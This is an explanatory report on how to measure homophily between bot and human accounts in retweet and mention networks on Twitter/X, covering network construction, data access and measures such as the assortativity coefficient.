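# Homophily between bot and human accounts in retweet and mention networks, and its effect on popularity

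## Bots, people and who interacts with whom

Homophily between bots and humans is the tendency of automated accounts (bots) to interact with other bots, and of people to interact with other people, more often than they would if account type made no difference. Researchers have studied it mainly in retweets and mentions on Twitter (now X). People often treat retweet and mention counts as a sign of who matters in a conversation, but bots can retweet as easily as people can, so they may account for part of those counts.

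Nearly all the data come from Twitter before 2023. After Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022, it removed large numbers of bots and began charging new accounts to post, as Ng and Carley recount in *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025). The findings may therefore not hold on X today.

### Retweets and mentions

A retweet republishes someone else's post, under the original author's name, to the followers of the account that retweets it. X now calls this a "repost", and Facebook's "share" works in much the same way. Retweeting requires no writing and takes only one click or one line of code.

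A mention is a post that contains another account's username after an @ sign. According to X's *mentions and replies*, the username can appear anywhere in the text, and the mentioned account receives a notification. The post goes to the sender's followers, but the mentioned account's followers generally do not see it unless they also follow the sender. A post that begins with a username appears on the home timeline only of people who follow both accounts, according to X's *About different types of posts*.

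Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), in *Political Polarization on Twitter*, distinguish retweets from mentions by their purpose. Users retweet to rebroadcast content, which raises its visibility. They mention someone to address that person in public or, less often, to talk about them in the third person. Replies count as mentions in their data because a reply names the account it answers.

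The meaning of a retweet is less clear. Analysts commonly read it as approval of the original post. *Growing polarisation around climate change on social media* (2021) does too, while noting that many users write in their profiles that their retweets are not endorsements. *Tweet, Tweet, Retweet* (boyd, Golder and Lotan, 2010) describes people retweeting for diverse reasons, including to take part in a conversation. Retweets by automated accounts are even weaker evidence of approval, because a script may retweet every post containing a certain word, regardless of its content. Mentions carry even less information about approval than retweets do. A mention can be praise, a customer's question or an insult, and an account may collect thousands of them because people are angry with it.

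The account that retweets or mentions another is the *source*, and the account whose post it retweets or whose username it writes is the *target*.

### What counts as a bot

In this report, a bot is an account run wholly or largely by software. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) uses nearly the same definition, an account "controlled, predominantly or completely, by computer software". Gorwa and Guilbeault's *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) shows that the word has also meant programs that index web pages for search engines, chatbots that hold typed conversations, and home computers that criminals infect with malware and use to send spam. None of these needs a social media account. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that people writing about social media sometimes cite the estimate that bots produce more than half of web traffic, although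 the bots it counts are mostly page-indexing programs.

Even among social media accounts the word covers very different things:

- A spam account pushes advertisements or malicious links at strangers. *On Profiling Bots in Social Media* (2016) also puts in this class the accounts that aggressively promote harmless but irrelevant material.
- A purchased retweeter exists to raise other accounts' numbers for money. X bans apps that sell likes, follows, retweets or views.
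- A scheduled news feed posts headlines, weather or earthquake alerts as they come in. It may never retweet or mention anyone.
- An openly labelled assistant does a job for people who ask. X's *About automated account labels* gives the example of bots that help users find vaccine appointments, and X now attaches to such accounts a label that names their owner.

The software behind any of these can be a few lines of fixed rules or a language model that writes its own replies. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the whole range.

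Researchers disagree about whether bad intent belongs in the definition of a bot. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) reviewed 103 papers and found that 52 used the word "malicious" for certain bots or their behaviour. Ng and Carley leave intent out, defining a bot as an automated account that handles content or that forms and breaks relationships with other accounts. In their view, the same technology serves both good and bad ends. The choice of definition affects any count of who interacts with whom. A study that looks only for malicious accounts will classify an automated earthquake-alert feed as human, and will then count people's retweets of its alerts as interactions between humans.

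Some accounts, called cyborgs, are run partly by a person and partly by a program. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether someone who schedules posts through Tweetdeck, a tool for managing Twitter accounts, is a cyborg, and whether the BBC's accounts, which post automatically under occasional human supervision, are cyborgs or bots. They find no agreed threshold. They also describe low-paid workers whom clients hire to like and share political messages by hand. Such a worker may do the same thing as a purchased retweet bot, for the same customer, and still count as human, because the definition depends on who or what operates the account.

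### The mixing table

When accounts are classified as bots or humans, retweets fall into four groups: bots retweeting bots, bots retweeting humans, humans retweeting bots, and humans retweeting humans. The *mixing table* counts the interactions in each group, with the source's type in the rows and the target's type in the columns. Mentions have a separate table.

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) distinguish human-human, human-machine and machine-machine interactions in *Human-machine social systems*, a review of groups in which people and autonomous programs act side by side. The mixing table splits the human-machine category in two because a retweet has a direction. A bot that retweets a person raises that person's retweet count, while a person who retweets a bot spreads the bot's post to their own followers.

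Here is a table for 1,000 retweets, with invented figures:

| | Target: bot | Target: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source: bot** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Source: human** | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Bots and humans here both retweeted their own kind more than expected, even though 140 of the bots' 200 retweets went to humans. Human authors drew 900 of the 1,000 retweets overall, so if account type made no difference, bots would have given 180 retweets to humans and 20 to bots. They gave bots 60, three times as many. Humans gave other humans 760 retweets, compared with an expected 720.

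*Homophily* means this kind of surplus: interaction with one's own type more often than a stated baseline predicts. *Heterophily* is the opposite, a surplus of interaction with the other type. (A common summary figure, the assortativity coefficient, puts the surplus on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is complete separation.)

The definition requires a stated baseline because the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose half of all accounts in the example were bots, and an analyst used the number of accounts as the baseline instead of the number of retweets received. Bots would then be expected to receive 100 of the 200 retweets made by bots. They received only 60, so the same table would show bots to be heterophilous. Either baseline is acceptable, but only the number of retweets received accounts for some accounts attracting more retweets than others.

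### A pattern is not yet a preference

Homophily in the mixing table is only a pattern, and several quite different processes can produce it. The word suggests a preference because sociologists first used it for people, who tend to befriend others of similar age, education or belief.

A preference for one's own type is one process that can produce homophily, but it means something different for bots than for people. A bot's "preference" is a rule its operator wrote, such as an instruction to retweet every account on a list of other bots. A person can prefer human authors only with some idea of which authors are human. People who cannot tell may still retweet mostly humans, for reasons unrelated to account type.

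Bots sometimes retweet other bots because they cover the same subject. *Broker Bots* (2014) describes retweet bots that select posts by keyword, such as all popular posts about "cricket". These bots don't check whether an author is a bot. But if the keyword is a share price, many of the posts they find will come from accounts that publish prices automatically, so they will produce bot-to-bot retweets that nobody intended.

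A single operator can do the same on a larger scale. If someone runs fifty accounts and has each retweet one post by each of the others, the result is 2,450 bot-to-bot retweets. Counting these as separate choices by fifty independent accounts badly overstates the evidence for a general tendency among bots. X forbids running several accounts for the same duplicative purpose, but recorded data still include accounts that broke the rules.

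Before users choose what to retweet, recommendation systems select which posts they see. If these systems seldom show people posts by bots, people will seldom retweet those posts, even if they don't care whether a bot or a person wrote them.

Platform rules can also push towards heterophily. Under X's *Automation rules*, in their version of April 2026, a bot may repost strangers' posts for informational, entertainment or novelty purposes so long as it does not do so in bulk. It may not mention strangers. A bot can send an automated mention only to a user who has asked for contact or clearly signalled a wish for it, and only once per interaction. A customer service bot that keeps to these rules will answer each person who writes to it, and so produce one bot-to-human mention for every human-to-bot mention, with hardly any mentions of other bots. A retweet table and a mention table for the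 same accounts could therefore point in opposite directions. (These are current rules; most of the published data come from years when Twitter set the terms.)

The cause matters because it determines what would change the pattern. Suspending one operator would remove the ties among those fifty accounts, but it would not change a pattern produced by the recommendation system. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs more than the four totals, such as the topics of the posts or evidence of who runs the accounts.

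### Account type and opinion

Much of the research on homophily in retweet networks concerns opinion. Conover and colleagues, for instance, labelled users as left-wing or right-wing and asked how far retweets stayed within each camp, regardless of whether the users were bots. Writers on bots use the word differently. *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media* uses "network homophily" for the tendency of humans to follow humans and bots to follow bots.

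An account can show complete homophily by political camp and none by account type. For example, a bot that retweets only posts by the senators of one party is retweeting humans, all of them in its own political camp.

Different kinds of homophily can also be mistaken for each other. If most of the bots in a dispute back one side, and all accounts retweet only their own side, bots will retweet bots more often than the overall proportions predict, even though no account paid attention to account type. Similarly, if bots gather around cryptocurrency and people around football, a split by interest will look like a split between bots and people. To isolate the effect of account type, an analyst has to compare accounts that share a side or a topic.

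### Popularity, and what deleting bots would do to it

An account's *popularity* here is the number of retweets or mentions it receives, not its follower count. *Concentration* is how unevenly that popularity is distributed across accounts. Researchers report it as the share of retweets or mentions that goes to the top accounts, or as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every account receives the same number and approaches 1 when a single account receives nearly all of them.

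The columns of the mixing table show how much of each group's popularity comes from bots. In the invented example, bots supplied 60 of the 100 retweets that bot accounts received and 140 of the 900 that humans received, about 16 percent. One way to test the effect of bots on popularity is to remove their retweets and count again. If bots mostly retweet other bots, the bots' counts should fall and the ranking of people should stay much the same. If they retweet popular people, those people's counts should fall, perhaps by enough to lower their rank.

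Homophily does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. The bots in the example are homophilous by the first baseline, yet they gave more than twice as many retweets to people as to each other. Their effect on the human ranking depends on who received those 140 retweets. If they were spread in proportion to the retweets each person already had, removing them would lower everyone's count by about 16 percent and change nobody's position. If all 140 went to one singer with 200 retweets in total, removing them would leave the singer with 60, and a reporter with 100 retweets, all from people, would move ahead. *Broker Bots* mentions accounts of this kind, which do nothing except retweet a celebrity such as Katy Perry.

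The test is also limited because it uses recorded data. Some people may have retweeted the singer only because a bot's retweet showed them the post, or because the retweet count already looked impressive. Their retweets stay in the data after the bots are removed.

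## Building the retweet or mention network

Raw data from a social media platform is a list of posts with account names and times. To turn it into a mixing table, a researcher has to decide which posts to collect and what counts as a tie between two accounts. These decisions can move interactions from one cell of the table to another or drop them.

### Direction and weight

Edges here point to the account being retweeted or mentioned, so an account's incoming edges measure its popularity. Martin-Gutierrez, Losada and Benito (2018), in *Recurrent patterns of user behavior in different electoral campaigns*, follow this convention for tweets about the Spanish general elections of 2015 and 2016. They draw a link from user j to user i when j mentions i or retweets a message that i wrote.

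Some papers draw edges the other way, from the author to the retweeter, because information flows in that direction. Examples are *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) and *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024). In these networks, the popular accounts are the ones with many outgoing edges.

Mistaking one convention for the other swaps the rows and columns of the mixing table. In the invented example of 1,000 retweets, the 140 times bots retweeted humans would be read as 140 times humans retweeted bots, when the true figure is 40. The assortativity coefficient is the same either way, so it can't be used to detect the mistake.

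Edges also need a weight. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues give the edge from j to i a weight equal to the number of i's messages that j retweeted. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* (2019) gives every edge a weight of 1, however often the pair interacted.

Counting every retweet gives a very different result from counting each pair of accounts once when a few accounts are hyperactive. Suppose one bot retweets a news account 500 times and twenty people retweet it once each. The bot supplies 96 percent of the news account's popularity if every retweet counts, but 5 percent if each pair counts once.

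In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected 13.6 million tweets linking to articles from 120 unreliable news sites around the 2016 US election. They scored a random sample of the accounts with Botometer, a program that estimates how automated an account is. It labelled 6 percent of the accounts as bots, and those accounts had posted 31 percent of the tweets. Some accounts posted the same article thousands of times. The figures include original posts as well as retweets, so they don't give the exact imbalance in a retweet network, but they show that a small group can contribute far more than its share to a count of every interaction.

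Counting each pair once removes the effect of repetition but not of coordination. The fifty coordinated accounts described earlier produce 2,450 retweets between 2,450 different pairs, so both methods count all of them. Counting every retweet measures the volume of traffic, while counting each pair once measures how many accounts are connected. A study that reports both results lets readers see whether a few accounts retweeting repeatedly produced the pattern.

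### The star problem

Twitter's data attributed every retweet to the author of the original post, even when the person retweeting had found it through someone else. Suppose that:

1. I writes a post.
2. J retweets it.
3. K, who follows J but not I, sees J's retweet and retweets it in turn.

The data contain edges from J to I and from K to I, but none from K to J. If a hundred more people retweet the post, each of them also gets an edge to I, forming a star with I at the centre. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues built their networks this way because Twitter's retweet data named only the original poster.

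If I is a reporter, J a bot and K a person, K's retweet goes into the table as human to human, although a bot's retweet prompted it. The human-to-bot count is therefore one too low, and J's popularity is zero no matter how many people retweet through it. An account that only retweets, like the Katy Perry bots in *Broker Bots*, can never be a target in such a network.

The star network can also overstate how often people retweet bots. If I is a bot and J is a person, the data count K's retweet as human to bot, although K was passing on something another person had shared. Whether the network overstates or understates the rate depends on whether bots more often write the posts or pass them on. In *A Large-scale Behavioural Analysis of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2019) found that bots rely more on retweeting and that humans write far more new material. Understatement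 is therefore more likely, at least if people do pick up posts from bots' retweets.

A star network, which links every retweeter directly to the original author, suits some questions. The retweet count displayed under a post is the total for the original, so these are the edges needed to study how bots inflate that count. Studying who spreads posts to whom requires the missing edges between retweeters, which researchers have to guess.

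*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes a common rule that credits a retweet to whichever account the retweeter follows that most recently posted or retweeted the message. This requires knowing who follows whom. *Post-hoc evaluation of nodes influence in information cascades* (2024) used a method based on the follower network to reconstruct the paths of 49,331 tweets about the 2019 UK general election. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) built nearly 4.9 million such paths by choosing the candidate source closest in time, but warns that exact reconstruction is impossible, partly because private accounts can't be tracked.

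DeVerna and colleagues object that people retweet much that they did not get from accounts they follow. At least half of the posts in X's algorithmic "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow. Their own method ignores the follower network and gives every earlier poster a probability of being K's source:

p = γF + (1 − γ)T

F is the candidate's share of all the candidates' combined followers. T is a similar share based on time, and it shrinks as the gap between the candidate's post and K's retweet grows, at a rate controlled by α. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight F gets relative to T.

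Suppose account I has 90,000 followers and posted 100 seconds before K's retweet, while J, a bot with 10,000 followers, retweeted 10 seconds before it. If α is 2, J's share is 0.10 by followers and 0.99 by time. The probability that J is K's source is then 0.32 when γ is 0.75, 0.55 when γ is 0.5, and 0.77 when γ is 0.25. In the star network the probability is zero. The choice of rule affects bots in particular, because a small automated account gets little credit under a rule that favours large followings but can get a lot under one that favours recent posts, if people retweet soon after it does.

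DeVerna and colleagues compared the star network with 900 reconstructed versions for each of two platforms. The Twitter data held 10,000 retweeted posts from the week of the 2022 US midterm elections, and the Bluesky data held 4,710 from March 2024. They ranked accounts by the number of retweets received and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement was between 0.19 and 0.33 on Twitter and between 0.45 and 0.61 on Bluesky. On Twitter, the top 5 percent of accounts overlapped by only about 10 percent. The top accounts lost a lot from reconstruction, while most accounts (91 percent on Twitter) gained a little because the star network gives no credit to accounts that only retweet.

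This doesn't prove the star network wrong about any given account, because nobody outside the platforms knows the true retweet paths. DeVerna and colleagues say their method is no more accurate than others. When they reconstructed rumour cascades from an older Twitter dataset, two reconstructions of the same large cascade usually shared fewer than a fifth of their edges, even under identical settings. They did not label accounts as bots or humans, so their figures show how fragile popularity rankings are but not how much a mixing table would change.

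Some platforms have kept better records of who retweeted whom. *Structural patterns of information cascades and their implications for dynamics and semantics* (2017) used a week of posts from June 2012 on Tencent Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. The data recorded whom each user had actually retweeted, for more than 432 million cascades. Even these records can miss a friend's role in spreading a post, because someone may see it in the friend's reshare and then retweet the original.

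### Retweets, replies and mentions

*Topology comparison* puts retweets, quotes, mentions and replies into a single network. This is reasonable for tracing how far a news link travelled, but it does not work well for measuring mixing. Suppose 60 of a bot group's 100 retweets are of other bots, but only 2 of its 100 mentions are. In the merged network, 31 percent of the group's interactions are with other bots, although the rate is 60 percent for retweets and 2 percent for mentions.

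Merging retweets and mentions into one network also distorts measures of popularity. Shao and colleagues found one account that mentioned @realDonaldTrump in 19 tweets, each linking to the same false claim about illegal votes. In a merged, weighted network, those 19 mentions would count the same as 19 retweets of Trump's own tweets.

Mentions and replies also need to be separated where the data allow it. DeVerna and colleagues note that replies have no star problem, because a direct reply names the account it answers. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues count every username in a post as a mention, whether or not the writer meant to address that person, so a bot that lists ten usernames in one post creates ten ties.

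### Which posts and accounts get in

Most collections start from keywords. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues chose neutral ones, such as "20D" for the election of 20 December 2015, to avoid favouring a party. The study of the 2019 UK election searched for hashtags including #VoteLabour and #VoteConservative and also downloaded everything posted by the parties and their leaders, so its data cover those accounts' posts more fully than other users' posts.

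A keyword search catches retweets more reliably than replies, because a retweet repeats the original text and its hashtags, while a reply such as "I disagree" usually omits them. Keyword collections also overrepresent bots that select posts by keyword, because both use the same words. The share of these bots in such a collection is therefore a poor estimate of their share of the platform.

Another source was Twitter's free stream of about 1 percent of all tweets. Gilani and colleagues recorded it for 30 days in April 2016 and collected 65 million tweets from 2.9 million accounts. They point out that it gives only a lower bound on any account's activity. If the stream is a random sample, it preserves the proportions of a mixing table that counts every retweet, but it overrepresents pairs that interact often. A pair that interacted once has a 1 percent chance of appearing, while a pair that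 interacted 100 times has a 63 percent chance. Counting each pair once is meant to limit the influence of hyperactive accounts, but it fails to do so in a 1 percent sample. Modestly popular accounts can also appear to have no retweets, since an account with 50 retweets has a 60 percent chance of showing none.

Gilani and colleagues then chose accounts to label by follower count, in four groups: around 1,000 followers, around 100,000, around a million, and more than nine million. Accounts with over ten million followers made up 0.003 percent of their data but 1.4 percent of the labelled sample, about 470 times their natural share. They oversampled these accounts because a random sample would have contained almost no celebrities. As a result, an average over the labelled accounts does not describe any real population unless the analyst weights the groups by their true sizes.

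Researchers often trim a network after collecting it. A common method, the *k-core*, repeatedly removes accounts with fewer than k partners until every remaining account has at least k partners among the others. This makes a large network easier to handle, but it can change the mixing a great deal. A ring of fifty coordinated accounts that all retweet one another survives any k up to 49, while a person whose only partners are three friends drops out once k reaches 4. In a different dataset, trimming might instead discard thousands of spam bots that each retweet a single customer. Because the direction of the change isn't predictable, researchers have to compute the mixing table both before and after trimming.

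Some accounts never get a label. Shao and colleagues could not score accounts that Twitter had suspended or that had deleted all their tweets, and suspended accounts are probably bots more often than others are. Suppose that in the invented example Twitter had suspended half of the bots, spread evenly over the table, before anyone could label them, and the analyst dropped every retweet that involved them. Bot-to-bot retweets would fall from 60 to 15, because both accounts have to survive. Bot-to-human retweets would fall from 140 to 70 and human-to-bot ones from 40 to 20. The share of bots' retweets that go to bots would drop from 30 to 18 percent. Yet bots would now retweet each other more than four times as often as the baseline predicts, up from three times, because bots have become scarcer as targets. One measure of homophily falls and the other rises, and the accounts behaved in the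 same way throughout. (Wrong labels cause further trouble, which needs its own treatment.)

Self-retweets are easier to deal with. An account that retweets its own post creates an edge to itself, which always counts as a connection between accounts of the same type. If bots in the example had also retweeted themselves 50 times, the share of their retweets going to bots would rise from 30 to 44 percent without any additional contact between accounts. Threads, in which people reply to their own posts, create the same problem in a reply network. Analysts should normally delete these edges before building the table.

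### Getting the data in 2026

In 2023, Twitter ended free research access to its API, the interface through which programs request its data (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). For a time, the main self-service alternatives were flat plans at $200 and $5,000. By April 2026, X had replaced these with a pay-per-use model (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). In July 2026, X listed prices of half a cent per post and one cent per user profile or follower record. Pay-per-use customers can read at most 3 million posts a month, while enterprise contracts have no cap and individually negotiated prices.

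At those rates, the 1.8 million tweets that Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues collected over 18 days in 2015 would cost about $9,000. The 13.6 million tweets in Shao and colleagues' main collection would cost about $68,000 and use five monthly allowances, and Gilani and colleagues' 65 million would cost $325,000. A reconstruction that depends on who follows whom also needs lists of followed accounts, which cost more per record. For the 128,930 Twitter users in DeVerna and colleagues' sample, these lists would add nearly $129,000 if each user followed 100 accounts.

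The EU's Digital Services Act offers a cheaper route, since it requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to publicly visible data. X was slow to comply. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that it accepted 4.7 percent of applications in May 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, €40 million of it over researchers' access. Researchers need not live in the EU or belong to a university, but their work must help explain risks to the EU, such as threats to its elections. A study of bots in a European election campaign would therefore have a good case for access, though one about bots and football might not.

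X has since agreed to give eligible researchers free access, speed up screening and stop prohibiting them by contract from scraping public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published in July. It has six months, until January 2027, to make these changes. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) note in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X promises "appropriate volumes" of data without specifying an amount, and that it could still block scrapers by technical means.

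In their audit of other platforms, 17.7 to 23.3 percent of the TikTok posts they had seen became unavailable through TikTok's research interface within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. If X's data has similar gaps, a dataset bought months after an event will be missing many of the bots that took part.

Bluesky, a smaller platform that resembles Twitter, is far more open. Programs can read its public interface without logging in, and anyone can run a server that holds a full copy of the network. Users wrote 1.41 billion posts there in 2025. Mastodon consists of many separately run servers, so researchers can collect data only from the servers they can reach. According to DeVerna and colleagues, both platforms credit every repost to the original poster, so neither solves the star problem.

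Mastodon and Bluesky both let bots identify themselves, as X does with its automated label. Mastodon has a box marked "This is an automated account", and Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes ticking it as good manners. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which lets an account embed labels in its own records.

A self-declared label is good evidence that an account is a bot, but a missing label is poor evidence that an account is human. The blog astral100, written by a self-described AI agent, reports that about 59 percent of the AI agents it has tracked on Bluesky label themselves. It also describes unlabelled bots that posed as ordinary people, including a nurse and a co-parenting father, and chatted with each other about hiking. The 59 percent is an informal count, but if it held for all bots, and labelled bots behaved like the rest, only about 35 percent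 of bot-to-bot reposts would be identifiable, because both accounts must carry the label. Labelled and unlabelled bots probably behave differently, since a weather feed, unlike a purchased retweeter, has good reason to declare itself. A mixing table built on these labels would count hidden bots as people, so its bot figures would describe only openly automated accounts.

### What a study has to report

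A reader can interpret a measurement of bot-human mixing only if the study gives:

- the direction of its edges, and whether it counts every interaction or each pair once
- whether a retweet counts towards the original author or an inferred intermediary, and the rule for inferring one
- which types of interaction each network contains
- the dates and method of collection, including keywords, links or account lists, and the sampling rate of any stream
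- any trimming, such as a k-core, with the mixing table before and after
- the source of the bot labels, the share of interactions that involve an unlabelled account, and what happened to those interactions
- whether self-retweets and self-replies are included

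## Measuring homophily when account types are known

Suppose every account is correctly labeled as bot or human. (In practice some labels are always wrong, which distorts every measure below.) Most homophily measures can then be calculated from the mixing table alone, but they can give very different results for the same table. The invented table below has 1,000 retweets, like the earlier example, but humans retweeted bots 60 times instead of 40. Bots make up 10 percent of the accounts.

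| | Target: bot | Target: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source: bot** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Source: human** | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

### Shares and ratios

The simplest measure is the same-type share, the fraction of retweets between accounts of the same type. Here it is (60 + 740) / 1,000 = 0.80, which is high mostly because there are so many humans. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of a network in which 90 percent of the nodes belong to one type and links form at random. That network's same-type share is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, slightly higher than in the retweet table.

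The same-type share also pools all accounts, so busy ones dominate it. The share can instead be calculated for each account and then averaged over accounts. *HOFA* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2023), a paper on detecting Twitter bots, describes both versions, which can differ a great deal. Suppose the 200 retweets by bots came from 20 accounts. One made 60 retweets, all of other bots, and the other nineteen retweeted only humans. The pooled share is 30 percent, but the average over the 20 accounts is 5 percent.

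Bots retweeted humans 140 times and other bots 60 times, or 2.3 retweets of humans for every retweet of a bot. As in the earlier example, they mostly retweeted humans but still favoured bots, which received 30 percent of bots' retweets and only 12 percent of all retweets. If bots had divided their retweets as all accounts together did, the ratio would have been 7.3 (880 to 120). Without that comparison, the ratio of 2.3 shows only that bots mostly retweeted humans.

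The E-I index (external minus internal) has the same weakness. It is the number of retweets between types minus the number within types, divided by their total, so it runs from −1, when every retweet stays within a type, to +1, when none does. The index is (200 − 800) / 1,000 = −0.6 for the whole table, (140 − 60) / 200 = +0.4 for bots and −0.85 for humans. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, warn that the index ignores group sizes and that a score of 0 does not mean random mixing. If bots followed the overall division of retweets, with 88% going to humans and 12% to bots, they would score 0.88 − 0.12 = +0.76, so their +0.4 is on the homophilous side of neutral even though it looks like heterophily.

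### Coleman's index and the odds ratio

Coleman's index builds the baseline in. It measures how far a group has moved from the baseline towards complete separation. If w is the group's same-type share and w* is the share the baseline predicts, the index is

(w − w*) / (1 − w*) when w is at least w*

(w − w*) / w* when w is below w*

With the second formula, the index reaches −1 when a group has no internal ties. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (Eminente, Omodei and Starnini, 2026) applies both formulas to a whole network, but an analyst can also apply them to each group separately.

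The baseline for each type is its share of retweets received. The index for bots is (0.30 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.20. Humans gave 740 of their 800 retweets to humans, or 0.925, so their index is (0.925 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = 0.38.

By this measure humans are more homophilous than bots, even though bots retweeted their own type 2.5 times as often as the baseline predicts and humans only 1.05 times as often. The rankings differ because the index divides the excess over the baseline by the largest excess possible. Humans exceeded their baseline by 4.5 percentage points out of a possible 12, and bots exceeded theirs by 18 out of a possible 88. Researchers who call one type "more homophilous" than the other therefore have to say whether they mean the ratio or the index.

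The odds ratio does not require choosing a baseline. The odds that a retweet goes to a bot are 60 to 140 for retweets by bots and 60 to 740 for retweets by humans, so the odds ratio is 5.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that bots and humans divide their retweets in the same way. Bots gave 30 percent of their retweets to bots and humans gave 7.5 percent, so the share is four times as large for bots, not 5.3 times.

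The advantage of the odds ratio is that it does not depend on how active or popular each type is. If every bot doubled its activity but chose its targets in the same proportions, the ratio would still be 5.3. But it becomes unstable when a cell is small, and infinite if humans never retweet a bot. Saxena and colleagues describe a related version that compares the odds of a tie for same-type and mixed pairs of accounts. It also counts pairs with no tie, so accounts with no ties can distort it. The version above uses only retweets that happened.

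### The assortativity coefficient

The most common single figure is the assortativity coefficient, r, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined as

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

Here eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all retweets that go from type i to type i, aᵢ is the fraction that type i makes, and bᵢ is the fraction that type i receives. The calculation for the table runs as follows:

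1. The same-type fractions add up to 0.06 + 0.74 = 0.80.
2. Bots make 0.20 and receive 0.12, and humans make 0.80 and receive 0.88. The baseline is 0.20 × 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.728.
3. r = (0.80 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.072 / 0.272 = 0.26.

So r has the same form as Coleman's index, but is computed over the whole network instead of one group. It is also a weighted average of the two group indices. With weights of 0.65 for bots and 0.35 for humans, the average is again 0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.38 ≈ 0.26.

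For comparison, Newman found an r of 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992. For American college football games, with teams grouped by conference, r was 0.59. The bots and humans in the invented table are much less separated than either of these.

Newman also shows how to estimate the error in r. The analyst recalculates r with each edge removed in turn, then sums the squared differences from the original r to estimate its variance. For the invented table, this gives a standard error of about 0.04, so r is about seven standard errors above zero. The method assumes that the 1,000 retweets are independent, but retweets rarely are.

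*Node Assortativity Coefficients and Correlation Measures*, in the documentation for the Python network analysis library NetworkX, defines a and b as proportions of edges. In a weighted network, a bot's 500 retweets of one account therefore count as a single edge. An analyst who wants to count every retweet should build the mixing table from the weights before calculating r.

#### The attainable range

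In principle r ranges from −1 to 1, but in most networks it cannot reach both ends. Cinelli, Peel and colleagues (2019) explain in *Network Constraints on the Mixing Patterns of Binary Node Metadata* that the formula for r with two types is closely related to the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. That correlation cannot reach 1 unless both variables have the same proportion of yeses.

In the retweet table, bots make 200 retweets but receive only 120. Even if all 120 came from bots, bots would still retweet humans 80 times, so the same-type share would be 0.92 and r would be 0.71. If no bot retweeted a bot, humans would still retweet humans 680 times and r would be −0.18. Given these totals, r can only range from −0.18 to 0.71, so a reader who judged the observed 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1 would underrate it.

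Fixing each account's type and number of ties restricts the range of r further. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a network of dominance relations among 16 wolves, seven female and nine male, in which r by sex is −0.153. If each wolf keeps its sex and its number of ties, r can only lie between −0.153 and 0.009. The network is therefore as heterophilous as it could be, although −0.153 alone looks like a weak tendency for wolves to interact with the opposite sex.

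#### Small groups

When one group is small, r is lower even if accounts' tendency to connect with their own type stays the same. *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (Karimi and Oliveira, 2023) shows this with a simple model in which pairs of accounts meet at random. A same-type pair forms a tie with probability h, and a mixed pair with probability 1 − h. If h is 0.8, same-type pairs are four times as likely to connect as mixed pairs, whatever the size of the groups. By its formula, r is 0.6 when the groups are equal, 0.28 when the smaller group has 10 percent of the accounts, and 0.04 when it has 1 percent.

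A drop in bot activity has a similar effect. Suppose a platform cut the retweets made by bots in the invented table to a tenth, and the bots chose targets in the same proportions as before. They would retweet bots 6 times and humans 14 times. Bots would still make up 30 percent of the accounts' targets when bots retweet and 7.5 percent when humans do, and the odds ratio would still be 5.3, but r would fall from 0.26 to 0.11. Someone comparing r between the two periods might wrongly conclude that bots had started mixing more with humans.

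*Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) reports a similar problem in real networks. It compares r, calculated by gender, with an estimate of people's underlying preferences. The two measures agreed in schools, where the groups were balanced in size and activity. In co-authorship networks, where the groups were unbalanced, r did not reflect changes in preference.

This is a defect only if the aim is to measure preference. In Karimi and Oliveira's model with a 1 percent minority, 96 percent of the minority's ties are with the majority. The network is barely separated, and r correctly reflects that.

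#### Asymmetry

Because r is a single number, it cannot show which type is responsible for the separation. Suppose bots had retweeted humans 60 times and humans had retweeted bots 140 times, with the other two cells unchanged. Both r and the odds ratio would be the same as before, but Coleman's index would now be 0.38 for bots and 0.20 for humans, because people would often retweet bots, which they rarely do in the original table.

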